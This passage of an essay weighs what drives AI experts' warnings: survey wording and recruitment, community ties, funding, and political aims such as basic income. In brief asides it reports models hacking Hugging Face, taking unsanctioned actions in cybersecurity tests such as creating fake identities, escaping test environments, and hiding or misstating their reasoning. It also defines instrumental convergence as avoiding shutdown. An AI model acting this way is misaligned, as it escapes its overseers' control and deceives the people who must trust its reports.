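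The typical researcher surveyed considered a catastrophe possible, but more than two-thirds of respondents thought that machines able to outdo people at everything were more likely to turn out well than badly. About 55 percent of those who answered a question about people's concerns over future risks from AI said that these concerns came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

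Open Philanthropy paid for this survey too, and AI Impacts, a small research organisation in Berkeley, ran it. Grace and colleagues thank Jaan Tallinn and Daniel Kokotajlo, among others, for their help. Critics have concentrated on the choice of questions.

### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
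|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

The last figure should be no higher than any other figure without a time limit. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe (another is a war fought with AI-designed weapons), so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. But describing a particular way something could happen makes it easier to imagine, and people tend to think things are more likely when they can easily imagine them.

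Adding examples can have a much larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which college graduates estimated the danger that AI poses to humanity's existence. Those who first saw the odds of other very unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who didn't. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but nobody gave them this test. Their median of 5 percent may partly reflect a view that the outcome is unlikely but possible.

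Forecasts about jobs are just as sensitive to how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked other researchers the same question about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is largely a bundle of tasks. A journalist could use the same survey to report that AI experts expect machines to overtake human workers within a generation, or that they expect it to take most of a century.

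Before the question about occupations, researchers answered several others, including one in which they named a job that would be among the last for machines to master. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics. The researchers may know better than anyone how hard those jobs are, or they may be playing down a threat to themselves, like the coffee drinkers in Ziva Kunda's experiment.

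Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the survey's questions reflected the outlook of people who already fear extinction. His complaint is reasonable, since one question required respondents to assume that machines able to outdo people at every task will exist, which some researchers doubt. Repeated questions about extinction also make it seem normal for an expert to have a probability for it, so a respondent who had never thought about it might answer 5% because 0% seemed arrogant.

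His objection weakens the 5 percent figure more than it weakens the comparison between industry and universities. Both groups answered the same questions, so slanted wording should have raised both groups' answers. The wording could have hidden a real difference only if it affected academics more than industry researchers, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

Surveys give a very different impression when they ask people what worries them most. In a 2026 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with the results from Grace and colleagues, though critics could cite it as evidence that the warnings come from a fringe. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation and a 95 percent chance of filling the internet with lies can still name the lies as her main worry.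 Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had similar priorities. In that survey, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of the 11 dangers listed.

### How recruitment changes the answer

Survey results depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the questions are worded. In February 2026, a poll of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median p(doom) of 25 percent, five times the figure for AI researchers in general. Most of these leaders presumably chose this work because they thought the danger was serious, so the poll is a good guide to the views of safety leaders but a poor one to those of experts as a whole.

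An audience at Harvard University was even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at an event on the subject answered a question adapted from the one Grace and colleagues asked. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. The paper attributes the gap mainly to differences between the two groups and between the two surveys. People who go to an event about extinction tend to be interested in it already. The Harvard audience was also asked to suppose that AI advances unimpeded, and chose from ranges, whereas the researchers in the earlier survey typed a number. AI had also improved a great deal between the two surveys.

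Even a survey that invites everyone can get unrepresentative answers. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 researchers are very worried about AI, and 30 percent of them answer a survey but only 10 percent of the others do. The survey would get 300 answers from worried researchers and 900 from the rest, so a quarter of the respondents would be very worried, compared with a tenth of the profession. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of this bias and found nothing large enough to change their results much, but with a response rate of 15 percent, they couldn't rule it out. The same bias could have affected Karger and colleagues' results more, because their response rate among experts was about a fifth as high.

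It is unclear which experts are best informed, so surveying only them doesn't solve the problem. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to machines with very different goals. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

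To people who fear AI, this suggests that many unworried experts haven't heard the arguments. Field's results make it harder to treat a calm majority as a considered judgment, since someone who has never heard an argument can't have rejected it. But the people who know a movement's vocabulary are often its members. A survey of economists might well find that those who can define surplus value are unusually likely to be Marxists, which wouldn't show that Marx was right. It would help to survey people who know the arguments well but had no interest in AI safety before they studied them.

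### Stakes that surveys don't measure

Surveys of AI experts rarely ask whether people own shares in AI companies. They usually ask where people work, which is a poor substitute. A professor may have advised a start-up in return for shares, or have most of her pension in technology stocks. An engineer who works on fraud detection at a bank counts as working in industry, but gains little if people come to believe that AI is dangerous.

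Different companies may also push their staff in opposite directions. Suppose that all researchers, in industry and academia, would honestly put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent. A third of those in industry drift up to 10 percent because their company's leaders talk about extinction, and another third drift down to 1 percent because their leaders dismiss the idea. The rest don't move. The industry median is still 5 percent, the same as among academics, although two-thirds of the industry researchers are biased. To detect this bias, a survey would have to compare enough of Anthropic's staff with enough of Meta's.

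Even a wide gap between those two companies could be a selection effect, because people who fear AI might choose Anthropic over Meta. To rule that out, researchers would have to survey the same people before they take the job and again a few years later, ideally including some whose shares had become valuable and some whose hadn't.

These surveys also barely cover the people who give the best-known warnings. Grace and colleagues sorted people by type of workplace, and Karger and colleagues chose company staff at random from research and engineering. A handful of founders with billions of dollars at stake would be too few to noticeably affect the results of either survey. Someone who has left a company can be hard to classify. Jacob Coxon would have counted as industry at the start of September 2026 but not by the middle of the month, though his fears and his shares in OpenAI had not changed.

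## Interviews, self-reports and the communities warners come from

Surveys seldom show how experts came to their views. Some critics suspect that AI researchers absorb their fears from friends, mentors and funders, in circles where sharing those fears brings jobs, grants and respect. This could happen even if everyone involved were sincere. The most direct way to investigate it is to ask researchers about themselves and their colleagues, although their answers are limited by how well they know themselves.

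### Interviews at companies and universities

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Some people expect such AI to lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI quickly designs a better one. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

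Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how close it was. Most company researchers saw a fairly clear path to it through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

The two groups also described very different workplaces. All the company researchers said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and one said the company's leaders raise their worries unprompted and "encourage us to think about them". A doctoral student said that someone who brings up an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said academics admire scepticism: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

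A wish to fit in could bias either group. A doctoral student may gain by sounding unimpressed, just as a young researcher at Anthropic may gain by sounding worried, though critics of the warnings usually mention only the researcher.

Participants had their own explanations for the divide. One former company researcher said that people inside had watched AI improve for years, while one argument after another that it would stop improving proved false. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate. Participants at the companies also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there.

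The interviews can't show which explanation is right. The four people who had left leading companies had mixed views on how clear the path was, which is weak evidence that seeing the work from inside doesn't convince everyone. But there were only four of them, and they may not have seen the latest models.

The study has other weaknesses. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and only about one in seven took part. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or contacts at the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which trains safety researchers and paid for the study. Seven others had written papers on related subjects, so even the academics were probably more interested in the idea than their colleagues. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and he used Anthropic's model Claude to classify some of the participants' positions. He told participants he would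 delete the transcripts when the research was complete, which makes his classifications hard for anyone else to check.

### How a group comes to agree

If people who strongly believe that AI will soon automate research move to the leading companies, the staff there will largely agree even if nobody has persuaded anybody. Suppose that 1,000 young researchers have each weighed the evidence honestly, and that 200 of them expect AI to automate most research within ten years. Half of those 200 join leading companies because they think no other work is more important, while only one in 20 of the other 800 joins. The companies then employ 100 believers and 40 doubters, so 71 percent of their new staff expect automation soon, compared with 12 percent of the researchers who went elsewhere. If half of the doubters at the companies later quit and all the believers stay, the share of believers there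 rises to 83 percent.

Everyone in this example still believes what they believed at the start. The only mistake would be to treat the agreement around them as extra evidence. A recruit who finds that eight in ten colleagues share her view may feel it has been confirmed, but most of them joined because they already held it. A professor whose whole department thinks the idea is silly learns just as little from that, because the people who disagreed have moved to San Francisco.

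Selection doesn't make the believers wrong either. People went to California in 1849 because they thought there was gold there, and there was. What they dug up was much better evidence of gold than the number of hopeful people in the camps. Similarly, what company researchers have found since they joined should count for more than how many of them agree.

Some of what they found in 2026 alarmed them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face that summer had started a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about safety. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. A company's staff can't change much in a few weeks, so selection of who works there is a poor explanation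 for a sudden rise in worry. Worried people may still have read too much into these events, and the report of a shift rests on one unnamed source.

### Ideology and apocalypse

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Émile P. Torres trace the field to a bundle of beliefs they named TESCREAL in 2023. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In the 1990s, extropians discussed uploading minds to computers. Singularitarians look forward to AI surpassing people, and cosmists imagine humans merging with machines. Rationalists try to reason better about big questions, and many of them do so on LessWrong, a web forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The last two movements are effective altruism and longtermism, which makes improving the far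 future a moral priority.

In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AI as capable as people grew out of the twentieth-century eugenics movement and still carries its racism and other prejudices. They think companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

This critique conflicts with the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch, because it implies that some founders of AI companies meant what they said. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that profit is "only half of the picture", or less, for AI companies. In Torres's account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind because they already believed that superhuman AI would bring either utopia or destruction, and Google later bought it in the hope of making money.

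Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) includes two objections to the framework. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls it "highly polemical" and says it ignores much of the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with Marc Andreessen, who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did, whereas many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone. Torres regards the two camps as closely related, since both want to colonise space and they differ mainly about timing. A shared ideology could explain why some people in both camps expect AI to become so powerful, but it can't explain why only one camp is afraid.

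The history of eugenics is more relevant to the field's values than to its forecasts. For example, *Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that company safety policies focus on catastrophes and leave out harms to Black people. That would be a serious fault whatever the chance of catastrophe.

Torres also calls the bundle a "secular religion". AI surpassing people resembles the Rapture, and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them resembles resurrection. The comparison is older than the AI boom. Robert Geraci published his book *Apocalyptic AI* in 2010. He told the Associated Press, in a story Value the Markets reprinted as *AI Apocalypse?*, that twenty years ago this fantasy "wasn't really generating a lot of money".

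An essay for the Social Science Research Council compares fears of AI with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. The list shows that people often predict the end without good cause, which is a reason to expect many false alarms. But it could not have included a correct prediction. And unlike William Miller's followers, who relied on a calculation from the Bible, people who fear AI can point to machines that have broken out of test environments. How believers react to good news is a more useful test. If their fear works like a faith, they would probably explain away encouraging results instead of becoming calmer.

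People who want more caution explain their opponents psychologically too. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what a number of speakers said about AI risk into separate arguments. One speaker likened talk of doom to a new religion and one blamed men's anxiety about their status, while six said that complacency and denial were holding up work on safety.

### Friends, careers and grants

Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied how AI safety became a field. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university club and reads about the dangers of superhuman machines. She takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. The real community, according to the study, sustains itself through forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.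 A member's friends, mentors and employer can all come from this community, so a member who stopped believing in the danger might lose them too.

Ahmed told Hendrix that she often met people who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community". This is good evidence that some people join for the community, but it doesn't show that they later adopt the ideas, and Ahmed's team didn't follow individuals over time. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two of the team's other concerns: heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike.

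Social pressure might keep members from doubting the danger, but they evidently disagree about what to do about it. Brennan described going to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct", because some guests work at Anthropic and others think Anthropic is part of the problem.

The amount of money the community has to give away is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, published its figures for technical safety research, security and efforts to bring people into the field in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Other funders are smaller. According to *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025 and Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026.

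| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, 2024 | $168 million |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, 2025 | $351 million |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, 2026 (expected) | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, annual rate in August 2026 | $65 billion |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | $81.3 billion |

AI companies spend far more than safety funders. A start-up founder whom Field interviewed thought the leading laboratories had to raise another $20 billion every year to keep going. Coefficient's expected grants for all of 2026 equal less than six days of Anthropic's revenue. A good engineer who mainly wanted to get rich would do much better at a laboratory than on safety grants. The grants are more tempting to professors and to people with fewer well-paid alternatives, such as policy graduates. Ahmed found that some computer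 science professors took money from the FTX Future Fund to get a term free from teaching, without asking what the donor believed.

A few people decide who gets most of this money. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff write that they need more people to assess and develop projects, and that they also advise dozens of other funders. Applicants therefore have a reason to describe the danger as Coefficient does. The funders also have ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the stock that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away was worth $112 billion at the listing price, and some of it may go to safety work.

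The closure of the Future Fund in 2022 partly tested whether the money sustains the belief. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried had set up the fund that year, and it closed when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed had wondered whether the whole community might be gone by 2023, but it grew. That counts against the idea that people were afraid only because Bankman-Fried paid them. It isn't a clean test, because Open Philanthropy kept giving and ChatGPT came out in the same month as the bankruptcy.

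### Fears older than the companies

David Krueger, who worked on the interview study with Field, told Canadian parliamentarians that the idea that the warnings were a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns "go back decades". According to openparliament.ca, he acknowledged that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but he thought they were mostly frightened of what they were building and wanted someone to step in and end the race.

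The dates support him. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines became more capable, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Another mathematician, I. J. Good, introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in the mid-1960s. Both men wrote decades before Coefficient Giving or commercial chatbots existed, so neither could have been motivated by its funding or by chatbot sales.

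This shows that companies and funders didn't invent the fear, but it doesn't explain why so many more people share it now. Many old ideas stay obscure until somebody pays to spread them, and this one might have spread because of grants, because AI improved, or both.

The fear could be justified even if grants did spread it. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces much of the alarm to LessWrong, whose users had spent years obsessing over AI, but adds that this "does not make them wrong". It says that if membership of a niche group disqualified people as thinkers, "academia would collapse overnight". A common origin only makes the number of worried people weaker evidence that the fear is justified.

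### Bengio on looking away

Yoshua Bengio came to the subject late and from outside that circle. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a 2023 essay, he describes reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio understood the argument but didn't let it affect his work. He thought AI as capable as people was decades or centuries away and, "somehow looking the other way", went on feeling good about his research.

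When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its mistakes. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected, and he cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years. He then had to consider that his life's work might do great harm. He writes that people want to see themselves as good, so they brush such thoughts aside or look for comforting arguments. Some days he wished he could still do so.

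Bengio's account fits Ziva Kunda's experiments, in which people played down threats to themselves, and it describes a motive that critics rarely consider. The timing also suggests that ChatGPT persuaded him, since he had known the argument for years and had no new employer to please. But other people may also have influenced him. Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed in the same months, and Bengio cites one of Hinton's talks.

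By January 2026 Bengio had become more optimistic "by a big margin", he told Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. His non-profit, LawZero, which Coefficient Giving helps fund, is working on an AI that would make honest predictions but have no goals of its own. He was "very confident" that people can build systems without hidden aims, but acknowledged that few others who worry about catastrophe share his confidence. Someone who only wanted to belong would be unlikely to move away from his new community's view in this way, and becoming calmer in response to research doesn't look much like religious faith.

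But the research was Bengio's own. He told Goldman that the leading laboratories suffer from "motivated cognition", because they want to believe their work is good for the world. Bengio has founded an organisation to make AI safe, so he has the same reason to believe that it will succeed.

### Ng on the rewards of alarm

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online and invests in AI start-ups, thinks warnings of extinction owe more to science fiction than to science. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch, he lists what people can gain by giving such warnings. He includes the commercial gains that other critics name, and adds that firms that help others comply with new rules can gain customers. He also says that alarm attracts attention and lets people present themselves as saviours. Ryan Calo, a law professor and friend of some signatories of the 2023 extinction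 statement, makes a similar point in Undark. He thinks most signatories are sincere, but that the warning raises the status of people who work on AI.

Ng says he has seen people make a mild statement about danger, receive praise and then make stronger ones. He suggests that they afterwards feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. Alarm could grow this way even in someone who never exaggerated on purpose.

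It could also happen to Ng, who had published a letter against exaggerated fears of AI two Halloweens in a row. He is open about his sympathies, including his strong support for open-source software, and he warns against applying his list to individuals, because the motives behind "any specific person's actions are hard to guess". He prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

### Employees' fears about unreleased models

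Five days after Anthropic went public, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described debates inside the two companies, drawing on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. The models were hard to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit before safety.

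OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Mills's sources were anonymous, so they couldn't become famous as Jacob Coxon did. Pollard notes that many Anthropic staff can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, so they stood to lose money if the story frightened investors. The sources were also complaining about their leaders, which was unlikely to win them favour at work.

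The story does make the models sound immensely powerful, as a critic could point out, but that part isn't hype. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The evidence that nobody can control the models is weaker, because it comes mostly from people whom Mills doesn't name. The two dozen sources, some from outside the companies, are also a tiny and probably unrepresentative group compared with the thousands who work there.

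AI companies might benefit from keeping their best models in-house even without a safety reason. In the 2025 interviews, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to reserve more of their most advanced systems for themselves. They mostly gave commercial reasons, such as denying competitors a useful tool and saving scarce computing power. If Anthropic or OpenAI withholds a model and cites safety, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether safety or commercial interest mattered more.

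### How well people know their own motives

Bengio and Torres changed their minds in opposite directions. Bengio spent decades building AI before he came to fear it. Torres spent ten years in the movement that worries about superhuman AI and now calls themself an "ardent apostate". Both defend their new beliefs with arguments but explain their old ones psychologically. Bengio says he was protecting his self-image, and Torres says they were filling "a religion-shaped hole" after leaving evangelical Christianity.

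Both may be right about themselves, but people whose motives still influenced them would probably say much the same, like the students in the lawsuit experiments who thought themselves immune to bias. Bengio does better than most by writing that biases probably still affect his thinking, though he can't say which of his beliefs they affect.

When a researcher says the evidence persuaded her, listeners learn little except that she probably isn't lying. Admissions that embarrass the speaker are more informative, and so are facts others can check, such as when she joined a group, what she had written before then and who paid her.

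Field and colleagues asked their participants what would change their views, which is more useful than asking why they held them. Twenty-two of the 25 discussed milestones or evidence that might do so. One professor said it would be a milestone if AI could write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and several researchers named the length of the tasks that AI can finish alone. If AI reaches a milestone that a sceptic named and the sceptic is no more worried, or if AI stalls and someone who believed in the danger is no less worried, that would be better evidence of a motive than anything either could say about themselves.

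## Basic income and other political aims

A forecast that most jobs will disappear strengthens the case for a basic income, which the government would pay to everyone. Some critics suspect that supporters of basic income chose the policy first and then came to believe, or pretended to believe, the forecast. This motive is easier to check than most because politicians and executives publish dated forecasts and proposals.

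### Reformers and owners

In the milder version of the charge, the reformers are sincere. A campaigner who has wanted for years to end poverty with cash payments may accept weak evidence that AI is about to take everyone's work, because it makes their cause seem urgent.

In *Tech Firm's Push For Universal Basic Income Is Self-Serving*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2017) makes a harsher criticism, aimed at the people who own the machines. He describes telling developers at Uber that their company was draining the taxi trade. They agreed and suggested basic income as a remedy. "Wouldn't that let us keep going?" one of them asked. Rushkoff had seen basic income as an obvious answer to automation, and he objects to technology executives' reasons for supporting it, not to the payments. He thinks they worry about who will buy their services if nobody earns a wage. He would find Mark Zuckerberg's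 interest in the idea easier to believe if Facebook weren't trying so hard to avoid tax.

In *Beyond Redistribution*, a post for the Law and Political Economy Project, Ava Liu argues that talk of basic income makes job losses seem inevitable when managers choose to cut the jobs. Shops, for example, installed self-checkout tills to save on wages by handing the work to customers. Liu writes that firms can automate more aggressively and keep control of the technology if the state promises to support whoever loses a job. She accepts that the payments would help people who lose their income.

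An economic model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) supports half of this. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $30,000 a year but cuts the worker's spending by $40,000, a loss that ten firms share equally. The firm that replaced the worker loses $4,000 in sales and gains $26,000 overall, but the ten firms together lose $10,000. If every firm does this, they automate too much and run short of customers. A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it keeps its workers, so it doesn't change the decision, whereas a tax of more than $26,000 on each automated job would. In this model, a basic income leaves owners as free to automate as before, as Liu says, but doesn't encourage them to automate more, at least while the number of firms stays the same.

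If company owners propose a basic income to protect their freedom to replace workers, we would expect them to want someone else to fund it and to oppose limits on how quickly firms can replace people. We would also expect reformers to have supported a basic income before they made their forecasts if wanting it led them to overestimate the threat from AI.

### The Triple Revolution

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, congressional leaders and the secretary of labor. Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. They predicted that "cybernation", their word for computers combined with self-regulating machines, would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. (The other two revolutions were in weapons and human rights.) Most people could buy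 things only because they had jobs, so the committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had evidence that seemed credible. Output per hour had been growing by more than 3.5 percent a year, faster than before, while unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent. The committee thought that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out many who had given up looking. It also calculated that private industry, through its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

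W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald prepared the memorandum, according to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*. The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History* reports that Theobald had already written a nine-chapter investigation of the threat from new technology, which filled a whole issue of the magazine in May 1963. His answer to that threat was a guaranteed income. His forecast and his policy therefore both predate the memorandum, and they are hard to separate.

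The committee also asked for public works, cheap housing, rapid transit, 100,000 new teachers a year and economic planning, much of which the American left wanted anyway. Theobald and the writer James Boggs added in a footnote that these proposals suited the old economy better than the coming one. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted the same forecast but used it to support a different programme, concluding that nobody could solve the problem under capitalism.

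It was wrong. Unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent by February 1966, according to the Conversable Economist (2014), and private employers added roughly nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The Vietnam War helped by raising government spending and drafting young men. But the labour force participation rate, whose decline the committee had taken as a warning sign, rose from about 59 percent in 1964 to 67 percent in 2000, mainly because more women took paid work.

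Congress had meanwhile set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, made up of employers, union leaders and academics, to study the question. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), blamed the high unemployment on weak demand, not machines, and concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Even so, the commission recommended that the government hire people who couldn't find jobs, starting with 500,000 posts, and that Congress study a minimum income for every family. The commissioners said their concern was "for economic progress, not fear of technological change". They kept their recommendations when unemployment fell, so their case for an income floor evidently didn't depend on machines taking people's jobs.

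### Yang and Sanders

The entrepreneur Andrew Yang ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of $1,000 a month for every American adult. By his own account, he concluded after the 2016 election that automation had destroyed millions of factory jobs and helped to elect Donald Trump, and only then settled on basic income as a response. He had previously run a non-profit that placed graduates in start-ups, and he wasn't known as a campaigner for cash payments, which fits his account.

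The journalist Jordan Weissmann, in *Andrew Yang Is Full of It*, argued that Yang misunderstood what automation does to employment and warned that "by prophesying imaginary problems, you ignore the real ones". He also pointed out that Yang's belief was fashionable in Silicon Valley and had brought money to his campaign. That gave Yang a reason to keep making the forecast, but it doesn't show why he first believed it.

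Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, is a better example of a politician whose policies came first. In October 2025 he released a report in which his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. His remedies included a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, shares and board seats for workers, and a tax on robots. He had already introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in March 2024 and campaigned for worker ownership in 2019.

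A politician who already has remedies in mind has a reason to accept a frightening figure without checking it closely. Sanders's figure needed checking, because his staff had produced it by asking ChatGPT which occupations AI could replace. But he isn't using the forecast to argue for basic income. In 2019 he said he preferred a job guarantee, because most people want to work.

### Altman and the OpenResearch study

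In a 2016 post, Sam Altman announced that he would help fund a study of basic income. The New Republic quotes him as saying that he had been "intrigued by the idea for a while", and reports that he was fairly confident some version would be adopted nationally as technology eliminated traditional jobs. The post contains both the forecast and the policy, so it doesn't show which he believed in first.

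OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman founded, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000, the control group, got $50 a month. Altman reportedly contributed $14 million of the roughly $60 million that OpenResearch raised.

The first results came out in July 2024. People who received the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others, and their labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower. They spent more on food, rent and help for other people. In the first year they also reported less stress and less trouble affording food, but these benefits faded.

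The results were less favorable than someone promoting basic income would have hoped. The researchers published them anyway, which counts against the idea that Altman was paying for propaganda. However, the study provides little evidence about whether basic income would work after mass job loss, because participants could still find jobs and $12,000 a year wouldn't replace most wages.

In 2021 Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, which would tax land and large companies and pay every adult a dividend. Liu cites Altman's projection of $13,500 a year after ten years and calls it hardly enough to free anyone from having to work. The tax would fall on companies like Altman's own, which would be surprising if he wanted others to pay. OpenAI later lobbied against California's SB 1047, which looks more like the behaviour Liu describes. But that bill was about catastrophes, not layoffs, so the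 lobbying doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to limits on automating jobs.

### Hinton's advice

In May 2024 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that he had advised people in Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, that basic income was a good idea. He was worried that AI would take many mundane jobs and that the wealth it created would go to the rich. Hinton calls himself a socialist, and he may well have favoured redistribution long before he feared job losses. If so, his politics might explain why he chose this remedy, but not why his view of AI changed so sharply in 2023. He has since said that payments wouldn't give people the dignity they get from work, which would be an odd thing to volunteer if his forecasts were meant to promote basic income.

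### Amodei's proposals

In October 2024, Dario Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that a large basic income might be part of the answer if most people's work no longer had economic value, though he suspected it would be a small part. Seven months later, he told Axios that half of entry-level office jobs might disappear.

Amodei set out more detailed proposals in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wants governments to track job losses more closely, insure workers against having to take lower-paid jobs, and give employers tax incentives to avoid layoffs. He suggests long-term income support, such as basic income, if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. Bloomberg Law headlined its article *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), but he clearly sees basic income as a last resort.

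Anthropic's accompanying policy framework is more cautious still. It sorts its recommendations by how bad unemployment gets.

| Unemployment | Main proposals from Anthropic |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Investment accounts for every American, partly in AI company shares; wage insurance; tax credits for firms that retain staff |
| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits; retraining; rules on how fast firms replace workers |
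| Above historical peaks | Income support for a large share of workers; new taxes, possibly on AI use; basic income as one of several candidates |

Anthropic (2026) says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the worst case. If Amodei had invented the forecast to win support for basic income, his company would probably support the policy more strongly.

The proposals also fit Liu's theory rather poorly. Amodei suggests taxing "relevant companies", presumably including his own, and Anthropic says it would accept rules on the pace of displacement. But those rules would start only at around 10 percent unemployment, which the United States has reached in just three downturns since the Second World War. Anthropic also insists that the rules apply to every firm, so they wouldn't put it at a disadvantage. And the tax would cost Anthropic nothing until Congress passed it.

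Such offers can also win goodwill. In the same week, President Trump said he would meet the heads of AI companies to discuss "giving back something to the public", and predicted that this would make AI "very popular" (Fortune, 2026). In his essay, Amodei rejects the idea that AI needs better marketing and says people worry about AI because the risks are real.

Executives in the 1960s had the same conflict of interest. Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM, sat on the 1966 automation commission but dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers because IBM sold them. If Altman and Amodei followed his example, they would leave AI policy to others, but the public would lose the advice of people who know what their next models can do.

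### People who accept only the forecast or the policy

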